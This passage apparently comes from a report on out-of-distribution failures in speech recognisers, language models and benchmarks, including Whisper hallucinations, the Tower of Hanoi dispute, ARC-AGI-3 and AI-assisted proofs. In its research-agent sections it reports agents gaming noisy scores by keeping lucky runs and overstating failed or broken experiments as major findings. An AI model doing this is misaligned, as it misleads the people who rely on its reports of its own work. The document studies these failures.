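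Mei and colleagues found hallucinations in only one of the six systems, Whisper. They confirmed 56, of which 53 involved speakers with aphasia and 3 involved the control group. They then edited some of the recordings, for example by adding a few seconds of silence, and Whisper hallucinated on 85 from speakers with aphasia and 65 from the control group. The rise in the control group is better evidence that silence causes hallucinations than the small differences in the earlier study, although the counts before and after editing may not cover the same recordings. Mei and colleagues also cite an Associated Press report that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had processed more than seven million doctor's visits.

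### Recognisers in 2026

In July 2026, Ayllon and colleagues published results for 40 recognisers tested on about 17 hours of English recordings. They kept this audio private so that developers could not tune their systems to it. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average error, 6.7%. Performance varied widely with the type of speech, even among the ten best systems.

| Type of speech | Error rates of the ten best systems |
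|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Second-language accents, such as Indian or Nigerian | 6.6% to 13.0% |
| Speech over music | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| Speech over noise, such as crowds or traffic | 12.5% to 19.5% |
| Conversation | 6.5% to 8.8% |

The researchers think noise is harder than music mainly because background chatter is itself speech, which software can't easily filter out. The ten best systems all also did worse on joyful or excited speech than on angry or frightened speech. Scribe's error rate was 7.8% on the first kind and 4.2% on the second. Both kinds are intense, so intensity alone can't explain the gap. Ayllon and colleagues suspect that training data contain too little laughter and excitement.

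These tests always contained speech. Wang and colleagues tested seven recent systems on 520 recordings with no intelligible speech, only silence, background noise, music, or speech too faint to understand. The systems wrote text for 5.4% to 16.0% of them. Whisper was not among the seven, and its rate varies widely with the choice of sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper's large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% on another collection.

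### Is hallucination an out-of-distribution failure?

The effect of added silence suggests that gaps in the training data contribute to these failures. If most training clips contain clear speech, a recogniser has few opportunities to learn that some sounds should produce no text. Developers create similar gaps when they remove very short clips.

But unfamiliar audio can't be the whole cause. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings on which Whisper had hallucinated through rival services from five companies, and found no comparable hallucinations. That comparison favours the rivals, because the researchers had picked the recordings for Whisper's failures. But Mei and colleagues did not select their recordings that way, and they also found no hallucinations in the other services. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper relied too heavily on methods from text-generating models.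 OpenAI also seems to have reduced the problem quickly. When Koenecke's team retried the 187 recordings in December 2023, shortly after an update, only 12 still caused hallucinations.

Aparin and colleagues also found that a simple linear rule could use the encoder's activity to separate audio that led to hallucinations from audio that didn't. Adjusting that activity cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech. The encoder's activity therefore reflected the relevant difference, but the decoder wrote text anyway. Similarly, Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood but drove into it.

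Another possible explanation is that Whisper learned from video captions to transcribe silence as "Thank you for watching!" People who make videos say this at the end, and captions may show it over music or silence. If Whisper's training data paired wordless audio with such captions, then silence was in the training distribution, and Whisper would have learned the wrong transcript for it. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't count how often this happened.

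Hallucination is therefore probably both an out-of-distribution failure and a result of design, made worse by faulty captions. Design also affected how Microsoft's service handled pauses. When Mei and colleagues first tried its default mode, it stopped transcribing at the long pauses typical of aphasia, so they had to switch to another mode. The recogniser missed real words because of the same kind of pause that led Whisper to invent text. Making a recogniser quicker to output nothing will reduce hallucinations, but it risks losing more of what people with halting or quiet speech say.

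## Do language models fail when problems depart from their training data?

A language model can mistakenly answer a common question when someone has asked an unusual one, much as a speech recogniser tends to write a common phrase when the audio is unclear. In 2023, researchers could demonstrate this with simple ciphers and sums. By late 2026, models had helped to prove previously unproved theorems, but they still did open-ended research badly.

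### Finding a problem the model hasn't seen

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The second stage includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

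After the first stage of training, almost any published problem might be familiar to the model. After the second, unpublished problems might be familiar too, because the training distribution now includes the model's own attempts at exercises the developer wrote or generated. Even a complete list of the web pages used in training would therefore not be enough to determine whether a problem is out-of-distribution.

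Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have got into the training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a clear case. Epoch's researchers asked models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Before the researchers finished their write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Its submission didn't mention SDPO, but it had searched the code for "SDPO" while working, and Owen and Bye believe that memory accounted for most of its score.

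Researchers have four main ways round the difficulty, each with a cost.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a known problem | Change the names and numbers in a school maths question | The model may have trained on similar variants |
| Invent new rules | Ask for sums in base 9 | The new version may be harder for other reasons |
| Use fresh problems | Set the question of an unpublished paper | Problems are scarce and experts must grade the answers |
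| Train a small model from scratch | Teach it a few operations on strings of letters | Large models may behave differently |

### Ciphers, base 9 and kiwis

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models first learn to predict text, they would be more accurate when the task, the input and the right answer were all common, even for tasks in which this shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, since reversing the shift works whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It seems to have produced likely text even when the letters spelled something else, much as a recogniser writes "warfare in" for "warfarin".

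In 2024, McCoy's team tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. The newer training had reduced the effect of answer probability but not removed it, since o1 still did better when the answer was probable text.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. In base 9, for example, 35 + 48 is 84, but a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic will answer 83. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 usually did better than chance, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers, though much of its skill depended on the usual rules.

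A drop in accuracy on unusual problems doesn't prove that a model is reciting, since a person who adds fluently in base 10 also makes more mistakes in base 9. The unusual version may also need an extra skill. For example, some critics had tested models on analogies between strings of letters after shuffling the alphabet, so that the letter after *m* might be *b*. To solve these, a model has to count positions in an unfamiliar list as well as see the analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that language models could solve the shuffled versions too. The version of GPT-4 they tested could write and run code, which made the counting easy.

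*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school maths questions into templates so researchers could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. The numbers in school exercises are nearly always meant to be used, so subtracting the five looks like the same kind of shortcut as in the stars and moons example.

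Companies have since replaced all of these models several times. School maths no longer separates the leading models, and the same is becoming true of harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote to be difficult even for specialists. A model with a high average could still slightly favour probable answers, but this would show up only if someone compared its accuracy on equally hard questions with probable and improbable answers.

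### Reasoning steps in a controlled world

Language models now usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested whether this reasoning generalizes to unfamiliar problems. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each problem applied a sequence of operations to a string of letters. For example, one operation might shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the next might move the last letter to the front, giving RNCCY.

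The researchers then changed the test problems in three ways: the operations or their combinations, the length of the strings or chains, and the format of the question. The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training but often failed completely on the others, sometimes after writing plausible steps. A little more training on the new type of problem usually fixed the failure. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought imitates the reasoning patterns in the training data and is a "brittle mirage" outside them.

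That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Some tests used an operation that had never appeared in training, and no learner could work out what an undefined symbol means. The tests with new combinations of known operations are fairer, so failures there are stronger evidence of a real limitation. But training on only a handful of operations puts little pressure on a model to learn a general method for combining them, whereas a model trained on the web is exposed to millions of combinations. The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce generalisation, but it doesn't show how widely a commercial model can apply its training.

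### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method.

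*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models solved small stacks, but beyond about eight disks they broke rules, repeated positions or gave invalid sequences. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that they failed at carrying out a long procedure rather than at discovering it.

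Critics objected that the models had reached their output limit. The table shows why this explains some failures better than others. Its figures are based on about 10 tokens per move and a 99.9% chance that a model gets each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
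| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, so a 15-disk answer wouldn't fit, but an eight-disk answer would, even if the model first wrote out the whole list of moves several times. The last column illustrates a different objection, that even a very reliable model will fail if the task is long enough. On this view, the sharp collapse comes partly from a scoring rule that counts an answer as a total failure if one move in a thousand is wrong.

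The Apple researchers answered part of this objection by testing one model, DeepSeek-R1, without the randomness that models normally use when choosing each token. It still collapsed, failing at eight disks, whereas with randomness it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but length could still have an effect, because a model that makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain kind of position will reach more such positions in a longer puzzle.

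*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 15 disks with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment takes this as proof of "intact reasoning capabilities". But the standard Hanoi program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Both sides chose a very familiar puzzle, and only its length was unusual.

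Later experiments tried to separate the two explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers asked for the solution a few moves at a time so that output limits no longer mattered, but models still had trouble at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models made each move through a software tool that returned the new position, so they didn't have to keep track of the disks, but their performance still collapsed.

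In one such failure, recorded in a *BeyondBench* (2025) transcript, the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then tried to place disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and marked the puzzle as finished at move 63. That is the right number of moves for six disks, but seven require 127. The model may have been following the outline of a shorter solution, though one transcript isn't enough to tell.

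The critics were right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested only solvable versions, and models handled more than 100 pairs. A large boat probably made this easy, because it allows a simple routine that works for any number of pairs. The original failures with three pairs are more informative than those with six, because the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

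The dispute matters less in practice now, because an agent that can run code can write and run a program that prints all 32,767 Hanoi moves. The dispute also did not settle how models would do on puzzles with rules that were new to them.

### Learning the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, was built to test this. Players have to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. Scores depend on whether players finish and how few actions they use, so trying everything at random earns little.

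Early in 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the benchmark in September. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols.

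The 99.9% came from a run with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, but never below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The games and the model were the same, so much of the difference came from how much information the model could retain. A low score on unfamiliar tasks can therefore result from a failure of memory rather than of generalisation, and this may also explain some of the failures earlier in the year.

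ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used for these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But ARC Prize does publish similar games, and developers could have trained on those or on imitations of them. If they did, the model had already practised working out unexplained games, even though the rules of these particular ones were new to it. ARC Prize also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

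Results from other games are mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI systems struggled to improve with experience at a complex board game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models had gone from struggling at the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, all within six months. Slay the Spire is a weaker test of novelty, though, because players have written a great deal about it online.

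### Theorems nobody had proved

A model can't copy the proof of an open conjecture from its training data, because no proof exists yet. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Several independent checks confirmed it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes checks of a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

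In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply large whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible. A system that always preferred the most probable statement would have repeated that belief, since nearly everything written on the subject supported it.

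These results rule out the simplest version of the imitation hypothesis, in which a model can only retrieve or lightly edit answers it has read. They are compatible with a milder version, in which a model combines familiar parts in new ways. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques, and a proof can be new as a whole even if each step resembles something in the literature. There are so many possible combinations that finding the right one is most of the achievement.

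Automatic checking made the search much easier. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of proving a certain lemma on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Lean rejects the failures, so the mathematician sees only valid proofs. Without a checker, somebody would have to read through 5,000 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong, to find a correct one. A verified proof therefore shows that a system can reach a new result, but not how often its unchecked reasoning is right.

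Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. They can do this quickly for a well-known conjecture, because the statement is short even when the proof is very long.

How much people contributed is harder to establish. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Radar Digital reported in December that the mathematician Carlo Pagano similarly guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, also in number theory. A good early choice of direction can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of more familiar ones, so even brief guidance could matter a great deal.

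A full record of the human interventions would help settle the question, but such records are rare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveyed tests of AI on long, real-world tasks and found that almost all lacked at least one basic element, such as documented interventions, public logs or an account of costs.

### Research without an answer key

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported how six models did on 11 tasks from their own workplace, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and a human employee would have had to revise or redo every task. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement.

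In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, but Astra didn't detect that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them grade themselves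 wouldn't replace an outside check.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more demanding test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

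The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and wrote those up as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different harness had nearly all the same faults.

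The lack of an answer key can't fully account for this, because the agents received criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance, and the reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' papers also broke explicit length limits, which doesn't depend on the graders' taste.

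In Epoch's SDPO test, the models that hadn't seen the paper also did poorly. With 3,000 hours of processor time each, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because the score was noisy, their many attempts produced lucky results instead of good methods, which can't happen with a proof checker.

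Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker, and part of it comes from a study that all three worked on, the one with the two rejected papers. Open-ended performance is also improving. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, and the best average in Epoch's workplace study rose by 17 points in a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

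Training may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning is easiest on problems that a program can mark, so models get far more practice at those. Published papers also present the approach that worked and seldom describe the weeks spent on one that didn't, much as recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to steer back into it. A model therefore has few examples of a researcher recognising a dead end and starting again, which the agents failed to do.

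Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain these failures, because some models also had trouble putting a known idea into practice. Fable 5 didn't match the SDPO paper's results even when Epoch's researchers gave it the text, and neither did newer models that had probably memorised the paper.

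## How is the gap between test results and real use measured?

Many of the failures described so far came to light only after a system was in use. To find them earlier, engineers need a test that differs from the training data in the ways that real use will. Building one takes five steps:

1. List the changes the system is likely to meet, such as a new hospital, a new city or driving at night.
2. Collect data that contain each change, or construct them by altering existing data.
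3. Keep whole groups out of training, such as every image from one hospital, instead of a random sample of images.
4. Report the score for the worst group beside the average.
5. Give people the same data, to check whether they find it harder too.

### Choosing the shifts and the groups

Tests for a system that acts should include changes that happen partway through a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle objects, includes shifts that are in place before the robot starts, which test whether it can work in unfamiliar conditions. It also includes shifts triggered by the robot's own progress, which test whether it can adapt and recover.

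Choosing test data at random fails when examples come in groups. Suppose ecologists have photographs from 300 automatic cameras in a forest. If they split the photographs at random, nearly every camera contributes to both training and test data, so a network can score well by learning which animals usually appear in front of each background. It will then do badly with a new camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, puts different cameras in the training, validation and test sets. Groups can also be types of misleading cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) held out whole types when testing models that answer questions about pictures.

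A system can have high average accuracy and still barely work for some groups. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, a classifier that labels comments as toxic or not was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time for its worst demographic group. With thousands of small groups, the lowest score would mostly reflect bad luck, so a low percentile is more informative. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.9%, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

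Researchers can check whether altered test data are still reasonable by testing people on them. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) reports that two systems, from Microsoft and Alibaba, scored slightly above people on a reading test in early 2018. When the Stanford researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a confusing but irrelevant sentence to each passage, such systems scored lower but people did as well as before, so the passages had not become ambiguous.

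### A fair baseline

A model may score lower on new data because the data is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields, trained on photographs from Europe and tested on photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to find whatever the training data. So they trained a second detector on a mixture that included some North American photographs, and tested both detectors on the same North American fields. The second scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so about 14 points of accuracy depended on training on similar fields.

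This comparison requires a lot of labelled data from the new groups. When the researchers didn't have enough, they compared the score on the new groups with the score on held-out data from the old groups, which is reasonable if the old and new groups are about equally difficult.

| Task | What changes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in photographs | Camera | 47.0% | 31.0% |
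| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat | Region and growing conditions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | Code repository | 75.4% | 67.9% |

(The scores for animals are F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, averaged over species. The rest are measures of accuracy.)

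These gaps aren't typical of all shifts, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the gap was large. They left out a well-known driving dataset after finding no substantial drop in performance across changes in weather, time and location. But their test only required the software to identify which kinds of object were in a picture. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset when the software also had to locate the objects, which is closer to what a car needs.

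### Repeating ImageNet

Even a carefully reproduced test can differ enough from the original to lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for choosing them. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

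Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is about one point. The results also count against a decade of tuning on the old test set as the cause. The later models had been tuned the most, so they should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Tuning could still have inflated every model's old score by the same amount, but Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the pictures themselves differed.

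A further experiment gave the researchers good evidence for this. Each worker selected the photographs in a grid that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, based on how often workers had selected each one.

| Average share of workers who selected the picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
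| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points between them. The original pictures had a selection rate of 71%, so the 73% set was the closest match and provided the main result. The match may still have been imperfect. With as few as ten workers per picture, some poor examples would have reached the target rate by luck, making the new set slightly harder than its selection rate implies.

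The researchers did the same with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. Models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new pictures, while people's average accuracy didn't change significantly.

### Accuracy on the line

Every model lost accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures, but their ranking by accuracy hardly changed. A formula predicted each model's new score from its old one: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

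In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards, with both on the probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the ImageNet replication and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

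Recht and colleagues had suggested how such lines could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the whole test is:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for any test set, so plotting models' scores on one test set against their scores on another gives a straight line. If the new pictures are harder and lower every score by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 78% and one with 70% falls to 51%. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single skill determines how well a model does on every picture, which is false if some models rely on shortcuts.

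### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better under shift as well, a high score on shifted data may only mean that a model is good in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

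Here β is the line fitted to models that nobody has specially trained for robustness. The example below uses the ImageNet formula as β.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 68.6% | 76.6% | +8.0 points |
| C | 70% | 57.5% | 61.5% | +4.0 points |

A and B have the same ordinary test score, but B gets eight more of every hundred shifted pictures right. Effective robustness isn't enough by itself, because a model like C can do better on shifted pictures than predicted and still do worse than A. If an engineer made C by retraining A to be more robust, the retraining lowered accuracy under shift by 7.1 points. The 2020 study calls this direct comparison relative robustness and recommends looking for gains on both measures. Few of the 204 models it tested had gains on both,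 and none had large gains on both.

### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Classifiers that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital, so the ordinary test score was almost useless for choosing between them.

The line can also slope downwards, so that a better test score predicts worse performance in use, as it did for the classifier that told cows from camels by the background. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) gives a real example, a system that detected trucks and buses. As the researchers strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its type, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test pictures with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and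 colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data can have a similar effect when the inputs include many irrelevant features.

Downward slopes are rare in published benchmarks, which is odd if shortcuts are so common. One reason is averaging. Suppose model 1 scores 70% on the ordinary test and model 2 scores 90%, and the shifted test has two parts.

| Part of the shifted test | Model 1 | Model 2 |
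|---|---|---|
| 70% of examples | 62% | 60% |
| The other 30% | 40% | 80% |
| All examples | 55.4% | 66.0% |

Model 2 looks better by more than ten points, although it is worse on most of the examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in seven standard tests, using between 710 and 4,200 models for each. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86, but within a subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total) it was −0.60. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The largest such subsets in the other tests were proportionally smaller, from about half of a set of online comments to 6% of a set of pictures in different artistic styles.

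A search through so many examples could find a downward slope by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the examples and others to measure the correlation. The slope stayed upward in random subsets, and there was hardly any slope among the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method wasn't just picking out difficult cases.

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a negative correlation shows only that models with better average performance tended to do worse on those examples, so the best model on average was not necessarily the worst on them.

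The choice of benchmarks is another reason. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identified the conditions under which a distribution shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. They proved that under those conditions, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data don't fall along a line. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited did show that linear relationship, so they measure performance on new data but are poor tests of whether a model relies on a shortcut.

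Rankings can also change with the metric. *ControlledShifts* (2026) tested networks that predict where road users will move next. Under shift, one network, Wayformer, had the smallest distances between predicted and actual paths but a worse collision rate than a naive reference model. AutoBot had the best collision rate, even though its performance fell by a larger proportion under shift. The naive model's performance fell the least, mainly because it was poor to begin with. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to which system is safest.

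### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a stress test. A new hospital can supply thousands of images in a day, but somebody has to diagnose each one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracy before and after a shift lies on a line, so does agreement, meaning how often two neural networks give the same answer. The two lines are nearly identical, and measuring agreement requires no labels. To estimate accuracy on new data, an engineer can therefore:

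1. Train several networks on the original data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on held-out original data and on unlabelled new data.
3. Fit a line to these pairs of figures on the probit scale, and distrust the result if the fit is poor.
4. Use the line to convert a network's original test accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

For one replication of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, and 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 is about 0.89, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 81.4%. The line Baek and colleagues fitted with the true labels gives 80.6%. Across the datasets with a good fit, the average error was at most two percentage points.

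The agreement line fit the camera-trap photographs poorly, accounting for only 42% of the variation. For a network with 80% accuracy on familiar cameras, that line predicts about 60% on new ones, while the line from true labels predicts 71%. An engineer could at least have told from the poor fit not to trust the estimate. The method also works only for neural networks, because the two lines don't match for simpler kinds of model.

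Agreement is most misleading when networks share a mistake. If several networks all identify cows and camels by the background, they will agree almost as often in zoos as anywhere else. The method will then predict hardly any drop in accuracy, even though accuracy has fallen to 50%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found this kind of error in experiments with misleading features, where agreement was higher than accuracy. The points in those experiments formed a curve, so checking the fit might have given some warning. A small labelled sample from the new setting would be a better safeguard.

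### Why matching the expert's action is a poor test

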